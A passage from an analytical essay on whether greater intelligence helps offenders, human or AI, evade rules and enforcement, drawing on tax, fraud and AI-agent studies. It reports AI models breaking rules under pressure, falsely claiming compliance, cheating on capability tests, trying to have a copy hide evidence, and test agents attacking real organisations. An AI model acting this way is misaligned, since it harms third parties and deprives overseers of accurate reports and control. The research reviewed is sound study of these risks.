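Some clients escaped penalties even after the leak had exposed and identified them. A stolen file was generally not enough to prove in court that an account existed, so the Danish authorities asked the account holders and Switzerland for confirmation. Often neither cooperated, and the authorities had to drop the case.

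### What random audits miss

Random audits of American taxpayers show the same weakness on a larger scale. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025; first issued as a working paper in 2021) analysed 105,167 random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people failed to report about 4% to 5% of their income across most of the income distribution, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the highest earners report their income more honestly than most other people.

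Guyton and colleagues tested this by looking for known evaders among the people audited. After 2008 the government put pressure on foreign banks and their American clients, and many people disclosed offshore accounts for the first time. The IRS had already audited 187 of them at random, and its auditors had noticed the undeclared account in fewer than five cases. Guyton and colleagues also looked at 41 people with American addresses and tax-haven accounts whom the IRS audited after its auditors had started checking for offshore accounts. The auditors flagged fewer than five. The samples are small, and people whom an audit had caught earlier would not appear among the later disclosures, but these limitations probably don't fully explain such a low detection rate.

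The IRS also audits people it suspects of underpaying. In an average year, it audited 17% of the top 0.01% this way, and the auditors recommended extra tax worth at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The random audits implied that the group had underpaid by less than 0.05%. So even if everyone else in the group had been honest, the random audits would have missed most of the evasion.

Private businesses were the other large gap. The auditors usually checked whether an owner had reported his share of the profits, but not whether the business had calculated its profits honestly. A smaller set of random audits, of a type of private company called an S corporation, found that these businesses failed to report about 20% of their income. Allowing for offshore accounts and private businesses raises the top 1%'s share of all unreported income from 11.4% to somewhere between about 20% and 44%,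 depending on the assumptions. (Guyton and colleagues count honest mistakes as evasion, so not all of this is deliberate.)

They explain the pattern by supposing that a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. Suppose lawyers and shell companies cost $30,000 and reduce the risk of detection from 20% to 5%, and anyone caught must pay the tax plus an equal penalty. The arrangement then saves an average of 0.15 × $2 = $0.30 for each dollar evaded, so it is worth buying only for someone evading more than $100,000. A person evading $5,000 would pay $30,000 to save $1,500, so an intelligent small-scale evader would rightly decide against it.

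Intelligence could still help rich people choose a good adviser or work out what an auditor is likely to check. The IRS data can't measure that, because they record income, not ability. They also reflect the audit methods of one period, and an auditor with more time and access to foreign bank records might have caught people those audits missed.

### Fraud inside companies

Company fraud, like hidden wealth, is hard to count because researchers normally see only discovered cases. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to get around this problem. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to expose any fraud Andersen had missed so that they wouldn't be blamed for it themselves.

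Suppose that, after the collapse, investigators discovered fraud in 3% of Andersen's former clients, which received extra scrutiny, and in 1% of other companies, which received the normal amount. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny caught at most a third of it. The new auditors probably missed some frauds too, so the true share would be even lower.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that only one third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year. The detection rate ranges from 29% to 52% across four measures of fraud. They also assume that clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen weren't unusually dishonest. If they were, some of the extra frauds found among them would reflect more offending instead of better detection.

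An earlier study suggests that luck with colleagues matters a good deal. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They found that detection relied heavily on employees, journalists and industry regulators, and not on the investors, auditors and financial regulators who might be expected to catch fraud. People were more likely to report a fraud if they had inside information or could earn a reward. Whether a finance director is caught may therefore depend on whether a colleague is willing to report him, however able he is.

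These studies compare companies and cases, so they don't show the managers' test scores. A high position doesn't guarantee escape. The University of Oulu's *Family background strongly linked to financial misconduct by corporate executives* describes a study of nearly 76,000 Finnish chief executives and board members between 1995 and 2019. Those whose parents had convictions for financial crime were significantly more likely to have one themselves, especially if the parents had gone to prison. Convicted executives were also more likely to have a spouse with a financial conviction, or to have grown up where such crimes were common.

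The researchers say that a shared family business or poor parents can't explain the results. They think executives partly learn this behaviour from people around them, but don't claim to have proved cause and effect. Because the study covers only convictions, it can't separate executives who offended more from those who hid it badly. If some families passed on skill at concealment, their children might be missing from the convictions.

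### Influence over rules and enforcers

Some people escape a penalty by changing what the law says or how officials apply it. Persuading a legislature to repeal a rule is neither evasion nor avoidance, because there is no longer a rule to break or get around. But someone who persuades an agency to drop a case is evading the rule, even though they hide nothing.

Organised groups have an advantage in escaping rules. If a rule costs one company £10 million a year and saves ten million households £1 each, the company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists to fight it, while each household has little reason to defend it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake so often defeat large groups with little at stake per person. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is meant to control.

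Lobbying may also help companies escape detection. In a 2011 study of large American frauds, Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu found that regulators were 38% less likely to detect fraud at companies that lobbied than at those that didn't, and that lobbying companies' frauds took an average of 117 days longer to be discovered. Lobbying may have made regulators reluctant to investigate, but companies that lobby also tend to be larger and more complicated. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

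Parking in New York gives a cleaner example of what position can do. Diplomats at the United Nations had immunity from parking fines, and between 1997 and 2002 they ignored more than 150,000 tickets. Then the city gained the power to take away their special number plates. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The diplomats' intelligence obviously hadn't collapsed. (Diplomats from countries with little corruption had mostly paid or parked legally all along, so inclination mattered too.)

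Underfunded enforcement can have a similar effect. Guyton and colleagues note that audits of high-income Americans declined after about 2013 because of budget cuts, and that audits of private businesses fell dramatically even as those businesses became more important. Evaders could benefit from this without lobbying for it or even knowing about it.

Kolt expects AI systems, like people, to shape the rules that apply to them. For example, an AI system that helps to write or enforce financial regulations might make them more lenient for its own transactions. He notes that Anthropic already lists several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour. The company invited the models to take part, so this isn't an example of an AI system manoeuvring its way into power. It remains unclear whether such influence comes from intelligence or from the position people have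 given the system.

### An inspection game

Game theorists use a simple model, the inspection game, to work out how an offender and an enforcer respond to each other. Suppose an offender gains 1 from a breach that nobody detects and loses 9 if caught. The enforcer inspects with probability p, and an inspection finds a breach with probability d. The chance of being caught is p × d, so the average result of offending is:

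(1 − pd) × 1 − pd × 9 = 1 − 10pd

Offending stops being worthwhile once pd reaches 0.1, where p is the inspection rate and d is the chance that an inspection finds a breach. If d is 0.5, the enforcer has to inspect 20% of the time. If better concealment reduces d to 0.2, the enforcer has to inspect 50% of the time. Below d = 0.1, even constant inspection won't deter the offender.

If the penalty for being caught is L, then pd has to reach 1 / (1 + L), so a larger penalty lowers the threshold. The table gives the inspection rate needed for three penalties.

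| Chance that an inspection finds a breach | Loss of 9 | Loss of 19 | Loss of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | Impossible | 100% | 20% |
| 2% | Impossible | Impossible | 50% |

Enormous penalties are an unreliable way to deal with clever offenders. An offender can't pay more than he owns, and judges may hesitate to convict if the punishment seems absurd. If a small fraud carries the same ruinous penalty as a large one, the penalty also gives an offender no reason to stop at the small one.

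So far the enforcer has followed a fixed plan, but a real agency will change its plan if inspecting stops being worthwhile. Suppose each inspection costs the enforcer 1 and catching a breach is worth 20. If nobody offends, inspections waste money, so the enforcer stops. Then offending becomes safe, people start again, and inspections become worthwhile. The game settles only when neither side gains by changing. With d = 0.5 and the original loss of 9, the enforcer inspects 20% of the time and people take 10% of their opportunities to offend. With d = 0.2, the enforcer inspects 50% of the time and people take 25% of their opportunities.

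In both cases the chance of catching any given breach is 10%. If all offenders become better at concealment, breaches and inspections both increase, but the risk per breach stays the same. A researcher who looked only at escapes per breach would wrongly conclude that better concealment had no effect. But an offender who is better at hiding than everyone else does gain. If the enforcer inspects 20% of the time because most people have a d of 0.5, an offender with a d of 0.2 faces a risk of 4% instead of 10%.

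In this version of the game, a harsher penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves offending unchanged, because the offending rate depends on the enforcer's costs and rewards. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1990. It fails if the enforcer can commit to a fixed number of inspections, as many agencies do when they set an annual programme.

People don't decide whether to offend only by calculating the odds, either. Andersen, Hanspal and Meisner Nielsen (2019), in *Do Financial Misconduct Experiences Spur White-Collar Crime?*, compared customers of Danish banks that failed after the financial crisis. Where the authorities had charged a bank's executives with misconduct, its customers were two to three times as likely to be convicted of white-collar crime as customers of the other failed banks. Most had no criminal history. If anything, the prosecutions should have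 made crime look riskier. Andersen and colleagues argue that the two groups had similar losses and saw the same national news, but that feeling cheated weakened people's moral objections to fraud.

### Repeated offending

A low risk of being caught for each offence becomes a high risk for someone who keeps offending. If each offence carries an independent 5% risk, someone who commits 50 offences has about a 92% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95^50). Halving the risk to 2.5% per offence still leaves a 72% chance.

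The chance of having been caught passes 50% at the 14th act for the ordinary offender and the 28th for the skilful one. But keeping the total risk over 50 acts down to 10% would require a risk of only about 0.2% per act, roughly one twenty-fourth of the ordinary offender's 5%. For a habitual offender, stopping early may help more than becoming more skilful, and knowing when to stop depends partly on patience and greed.

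In practice, the risk of being caught is seldom independent from one act to the next. An offender may learn from each success, which lowers the risk, or may leave a pattern that lets investigators connect the acts. Being caught for one act can also expose all the earlier ones. An HSBC client who had carefully hidden money for 20 years was exposed, along with thousands of others, when Falciani copied the files. Paying an expert for help reduces some risks, but the client can then be exposed by the expert's mistakes or by an employee of the expert who reports the scheme out of conscience.

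### How enforcers learn and share information

An individual offender learns mainly from his own experience, while a tax authority can learn from thousands of cases. If an adviser sells the same scheme to 500 people, an inspector who understands one client's return knows what to look for in the other 499. The adviser's intelligence helps all 500 clients, but only until the authority discovers the scheme.

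Whether other organisations report a person's income to the tax agency matters even more. According to IRS estimates cited by Guyton and colleagues, under-reporting is 63% for income about which the agency receives little or no outside information, such as the profits of many one-person businesses. It is 7% where banks and others report the income, and 1% for wages, where employers also deduct the tax in advance. Some people may choose cash businesses to evade tax, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

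Offshore accounts were once much easier to hide because banks didn't share account information with foreign tax authorities. In 2009 the G20 countries pressed tax havens to provide bank records on request, and the number of Scandinavians using tax amnesties, negligible until then, rose sharply. American authorities took foreign banks to court, obtained clients' records, and offered people a way to come forward without criminal charges. Guyton and colleagues identified 31,752 Americans who reported accounts in tax havens for the first time between 2009 and 2011. They disclosed $124 billion, about 12% of the estimated $1 trillion that American households held in tax havens in 2007, which suggests that most of the money remained hidden. A law requiring foreign banks to report American clients' accounts took effect in 2014.

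Enforcers now use AI to search this growing body of information. The IRS announced in 2023 that AI would help it choose 75 of the largest American partnerships for audit, complex private businesses of a kind that its random audits had barely examined. The US Treasury said in 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in one year. That is the department's own figure, and we can't calculate a detection rate from it without knowing how much fraud the system missed. In the inspection game, though, a computer that checks every return raises p to 1 at little cost, so a 10% chance of spotting a breach is enough to deter it.

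Kolt suggests that AI agents might go further, finding tax evasion and benefit fraud or watching street cameras for traffic offences. Authorities have always enforced laws only partially, because officials have limited time and attention. AI systems working at superhuman speed and scale could for the first time allow what he calls "perfect enforcement", with a penalty for even the smallest breach.

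He thinks this would probably make things worse. People have often resisted unjust laws by openly breaking them, and perfect enforcement could make that impossible. Someone trying to challenge a law might be punished before a court hears their argument. Authoritarian governments could use such a system against dissidents, and the companies that build it could keep it from enforcing laws that hurt their business.

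Kolt offers this as a warning about the future, not a finding, and the offshore cases give some reason to doubt that enforcement will ever be perfect. A lack of cooperation from Switzerland stopped the Danish authorities, and faster computers wouldn't have changed that. But if AI does make concealment nearly useless, influence will become more valuable, because the surest way to escape will be to have a say in which laws the system enforces and against whom.

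## How AI systems behave under rules

AI systems can break rules as well as help to enforce them. Researchers can repeat a test on a model hundreds of times and log everything it does, which they could never do with a person. Criminologists studying uncaught burglars have to rely on the burglars' own accounts of what they did.

Few of these tests measure evasion in the full sense, because nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent. Kolt notes that AI agents aren't legal persons and that the people who deploy them may be hard to hold liable, but that the agents' actions will still either comply with the law or violate it. Most tests measure either a model's ability to find a way around a rule or whether it breaks a rule when that would help it finish a task, which is closer to inclination. Hardly any include an enforcer trying to catch the model.

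### Searching for tax loopholes

Finding a gap in a law requires understanding it, and language models (the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents) have been unreliable at this. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o found an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three ways of asking. One remedy is to have the model translate the law into formal rules and leave the logic to a conventional program, an approach that *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) also favours. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) uses a formal version of the law to search for loopholes. Simulated taxpayers try out whatever the rules allow, and an unusually profitable series of steps suggests a loophole. Much of this is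 exhaustive search, which doesn't require much general intelligence, but someone has to translate the law first, which is expensive.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether language models could devise schemes for reducing tax. They collected 36 known American schemes, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. The published descriptions leave out details, so an expert spent at least nine hours reconstructing each scheme. The researchers then gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. An expert gave the top mark only to schemes that would work both legally and commercially.

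OpenAI's o1-preview got the top mark for 11 of the 36 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7. With so few schemes, that difference could easily be due to chance. One of o1-preview's successful schemes appears to be new, since the researchers found no sign of it in court decisions or official documents. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested whether four models could recognise a scheme that doesn't work, by changing one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it would certainly fail and asking the models about the altered schemes. A scheme is "viable" if a taxpayer who disclosed it could argue for it reasonably enough to have a chance of avoiding penalties, and "correct" if its legal claim is right.

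| Model | Broken schemes accepted as viable | Broken schemes accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

An expert would have accepted none of them. The first three are stronger models that reason at length before answering, and Llama was the weaker baseline. The zeros make the stronger models look better than they are, because the researchers kept rewording the broken steps until those three stopped calling any of them correct. The researchers didn't track the "viable" answers while rewording, so the "viable" column is a fairer comparison, and Llama still did much worse on it.

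A taxpayer who uses a scheme that doesn't work may be penalized. The models were poor at marking complete schemes. The rank correlation between their marks and the expert's was only 0.30 to 0.48, depending on the model. So a taxpayer who got 36 schemes from o1-preview might have 11 good ones and still need an expert to identify them. Tax authorities can also use models to find gaps before taxpayers do. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their schemes with researchers at the American tax authority but published only five.

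### Ambiguous instructions

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models would take advantage of an ambiguous request. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many objects as it could while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". Giving one object arguably satisfies the request, though people who ask for "some" normally want more than one.

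Meta's Llama 3.1 70B used the loophole in 318 of 480 trials by giving away only one object, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also used it. When the researchers asked separately what the user wanted, all but three small models answered correctly every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Qwen models therefore understood the request as well as Llama did, but they generally gave away more than one object.

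Choi and colleagues ran another experiment using rules of the form "A and B or C". For example, a card game might award 10 points if a card "is a diamond and is white or has the letter H", and 90 points otherwise. A black heart with an H on it earns 10 points if the player groups "diamond and white" together, but 90 if the player groups "white or has the letter H" together. The researchers then swapped the two payouts. A player who always read the rule the same way would earn 90 points in one version and 10 in the other, so only a player who changed the reading to suit the payout would earn 90 in both.

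Claude 3.7 Sonnet had mostly passed up the loophole in "some", but it exploited this one more often than any other model did, though far from every time. Larger Qwen models also exploited it more often than smaller ones. When the rule was clear, the stronger models nearly always followed it, even when they lost points by doing so. But some models trained to reason at length didn't exploit the ambiguity, although the largest of them understood what the opponent wanted and handled the clear cases almost perfectly.

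The researchers ran the same kind of test with tax rules, but the results are harder to interpret because several models chose the reading with the lower tax and also judged that the government would prefer them to pay less. The largest Qwen model picked the higher payment as the government's preference only about 4% of the time, and some models' responses included the argument that high tax rates can reduce revenue. A model that believes the government prefers the lower payment isn't knowingly defeating the rule's purpose by choosing it.

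Stronger models were often better at exploiting loopholes, but the experimenters had given them their goals. A model that is better at following instructions will try harder to keep its pencils when told to keep them. The experiments are therefore decent evidence of the models' ability, but little evidence of what they would do without such an instruction.

### Breaking a rule to finish a job

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn ran an early test of whether an AI agent would obey the law, using GPT-4 as a trader in a simulated company. According to the summary in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), the model made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager to perform, then concealed its reasoning when it reported back. Strong prohibitions in its standing instructions made deception less common but didn't eliminate it. The study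 showed that a language model could break the law and hide the reason without anyone telling it to, but it can't show whether a more capable model would do so more often.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in situations where an ethical, legal or safety rule conflicted with a performance target. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models broke the rule at least a quarter of the time. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, so an inability to tell right from wrong doesn't fully explain their violations.

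Okamoto and colleagues had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant choosing a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation required the supplier to have a particular certificate. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so complying cost an extra $2,400. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

Okamoto and colleagues found that neither a model's benchmark scores nor its developer's account of its training predicted how well it would comply. Size didn't predict compliance either. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), ranked second, well ahead of some models many times larger. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, ranked below fourth.

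The models also responded strangely to penalties. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and didn't mention a fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. In Becker's model, even a small expected fine should make offending slightly less attractive than no fine at all. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. (Each percentage for a single model and condition rests on at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 34% is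 hard to put down to chance.)

Most of the violations would have been easy for an auditor to catch, because in 96% of them the model mentioned the regulation in its answer and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. But the models weren't instructed to hide anything, so this doesn't show that they were unable to.

### Where the rule is written

How likely a model is to break a rule also depends on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run, on 97 kinds of everyday work in seven simulated organisations with staff lists, internal documents and office software. In the main tests, the model could finish the job only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring a second signature before a payment. The user stated the rule in one version, while in another it appeared only in an internal document that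 the task pointed to.

Lee and colleagues also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to complete the task and up to six automatic reminders if the model stopped early.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule was in the model's context before it used any of the work tools. In a sample of those cases, the model had usually written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The reason it gave most often was the user's goal.

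The 12 models fell into two groups. Without pressure, six broke the documented rule in 50% to 66% of tasks and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Models from the same developer were always in the same group, whatever their size. Both of OpenAI's models and all three of Google's broke the rule often, while both versions of GLM, both of DeepSeek and both of Qwen rarely did. If intelligence were the main influence, the large and small models from one developer should have differed more. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

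A single test reveals little about a model's character. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was one of the most obedient models in the purchasing study, where its standing instructions included the regulation. In *Unfinished-Bench*, it broke documented rules in 89.7% of tasks under pressure, the worst result of the 12 models, but in only 15.5% when the user stated the rule. Its obedience varied this much even though its ability was the same in each case.

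A weak model can also look law-abiding because it can't do the job. Lee and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's smaller model often didn't use any work tools at all, so some of its apparent good behaviour was a failure to do the task. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European Union law when carrying out harmless requests, had to discard trials in which the agent didn't use the tool needed for the task. In the worst category, only about 30% of trials used it, even after the requests had been reworded. Without such a check, a more capable model could appear more lawless merely because it gets far enough into the task to break a rule.

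Some models broke rules and then misled their supervisors about it. In a sample of violations that occurred only under pressure, Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, Meta's Muse Glimmer in 12 of 19, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. A manager who relied on these reports would have missed many violations, but Lee and colleagues found all of the violations by checking the software's records. Whether a false report helps an agent escape depends on what other evidence the enforcer checks.

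### Telling an agent to obey the law

Reminding an agent to obey the law costs almost nothing, and it often works. Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, asked 11 models to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and business presentations. Half the available pictures were free to use and half were under copyright. They looked alike, so a model had to open a file's details to find out which was which. The researchers gave the same tasks to 176 people without legal training. These are the shares who chose a copyrighted picture for the website:

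| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 16.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 64.6% |

Picking pictures at random would produce a copyrighted one half the time. Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and Claude 4.5 Opus, the most compliant model on average, did not do much better. If an agent always obeyed after checking the copyright information and otherwise chose at random, a violation rate of 38% would mean that it checked about a quarter of the time, and a rate of 11% would mean that it checked nearly four fifths of the time. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations and found that in about 45 the model had never opened the copyright information, which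 is closer to carelessness than to evasion.

Averaged over all the tasks and instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose copyrighted pictures 36.2% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so 32.3% and 30.6% of the time. Obeying a rule also takes ability, since an agent has to notice that the rule applies, find the relevant facts and remember them. Some violations occurred because a model identified a picture as copyrighted but lost track of this after looking at many others. A more capable model may therefore break fewer rules by accident, even if it is also better able to break them on purpose.

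People responded to the reminder more strongly than any model did, although there were only about 15 people in each condition. When told not to worry about licences, people and open models behaved worse, but closed models behaved better than they had with no mention of copyright. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may prompt closed models to take it into account.

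Okamoto and colleagues gave the purchasing assistant a more general reminder to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. They had a simulated employee press the assistant to break the regulation in nine different ways. The reminder raised compliance by 76 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 9 for Mistral Small and 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash.

An urgent deadline reduced compliance more than any other pressure. When the regulation was stated neutrally, the fine was small and there was no reminder, all 12 models complied 9% of the time or less. With the reminder, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, but DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 31B still never did. An employer who tests an agent's honesty without a deadline could badly misjudge how it would behave under one.

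### Cheating on tests

Models can also break the rules of the tests that measure their ability. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model repeatedly exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same software.

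The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating successfully four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (3 out of 6) if the researchers discard the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore longer than the model's time horizon by the first method, equal to it by the second and shorter by the third. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed even more between methods.

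| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's usual method put the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for a skill other than the one being tested. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

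None of the three figures measures skill at evasion either, because METR removed or reclassified only the cheating it detected. If a model cheated well enough to fool METR, the attempt would count as an honest success under every method, so the model could score high even under the strictest one.

It is hard to say how quickly cheating has increased from one model generation to the next. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, puts the earlier GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours under METR's usual method and 13 hours with exploits allowed, but the article is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence. If the figures are right, allowing cheating multiplied the estimate by 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated ten times as often, because METR's estimates grow very quickly near the upper limit of its tasks. METR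 also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats.

METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It would be more worried if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. This isn't pure speculation. Incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that models have become more honest or that they have become better at hiding. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

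### Two models in a British test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured how well seven models could solve a hacking exercise. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

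| | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |

AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other five models' 44 combined runs. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its larger number of runs explains little of the gap. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, with Mythos 5 higher, less than 2% of the time.

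The runs weren't independent, though. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used public messages and materials it had left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside its limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went outside their limits even with correct instructions.

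Another possible explanation for the gap between the two models is that GPT-5.6 Sol was just as able to do what Mythos 5 did but less inclined to try. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. *Copyright-Bench* and the purchasing study suggest that an explicit instruction could have changed the numbers considerably. Greater ability could even reduce the count, because an agent that can solve the exercise as intended has no reason to try another way.

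The most serious actions failed. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the people who ran it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The count of 17 therefore includes attempts that people stopped. It would not include any case where a model acted outside its limits and left no trace.

### How quickly people noticed

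The agents in AISI's test took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, which means they had up to three days before AISI stopped them. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. On the morning of the 28th, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and within about an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI easily identified the agents responsible because it was running them itself.

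Identification took longer when the victim and the operator were different organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and *Fortune*'s coverage that month.

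Other cases took even longer to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest tests, although Anthropic may have known about the breaches for part of that time.

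These delays are a poor measure of how clever the agents were. In AISI's case, better monitoring might have shortened the delay without any change in the agent. Other incidents may also have gone undiscovered. All three organisations could examine records of what their own agents had done, but someone investigating an agent run by an unknown person on a private computer would have to identify it without such records.

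## Whether the link is necessary

The delays in catching AI agents, like arrest records and tax data, are evidence about particular cases. They can't establish that greater intelligence must bring a greater ability to evade, because a necessary link holds in every possible case, and showing that takes an argument.

The claim could also mean either that more intelligence always improves an offender's chance of escape (the strict reading) or that it never reduces it (the weak reading). If a more intelligent offender and a less intelligent one have the same chance, the strict reading is false but the weak one may still be true.

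### The argument from definition

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. Escaping a penalty is a goal.
3. Therefore a more intelligent agent is better able to escape penalties.

Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily mean a greater ability to evade rules and law enforcement, because an agent can be better at achieving goals overall but worse at this one. The winner of a decathlon may come last in the javelin. Similarly, in the toy example of Legg and Hutter's measure, agent A was more intelligent than agent B but much worse at evasion.

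A defender could tighten the definition, so that one agent counts as more intelligent than another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. That makes the weak claim true by definition, but few pairs of agents could then be ranked. If two agents are equally likely to be better at each of ten unrelated skills, the chance that one of them is better at all ten is 1 in 512. People's abilities tend to go together, which raises the chance. But we would still have to find out who was the better evader before we could say who was more intelligent, so we couldn't use intelligence to predict evasion.

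Defining intelligence as success also means counting other causes of success, such as wealth, as intelligence. One identical twin might inherit a fortune and pay a bank to hide it, while the other hides cash at home and the tax office finds it. The first twin kept her money hidden, but nobody would say the inheritance made her cleverer.

Carlsmith avoids this by using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He explicitly excludes broader meanings, such as achieving objectives. He accepts that these abilities vary separately but thinks we can still rank some agents, much as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack although houses differ in many ways. This definition leaves open whether more intelligent agents escape more often.

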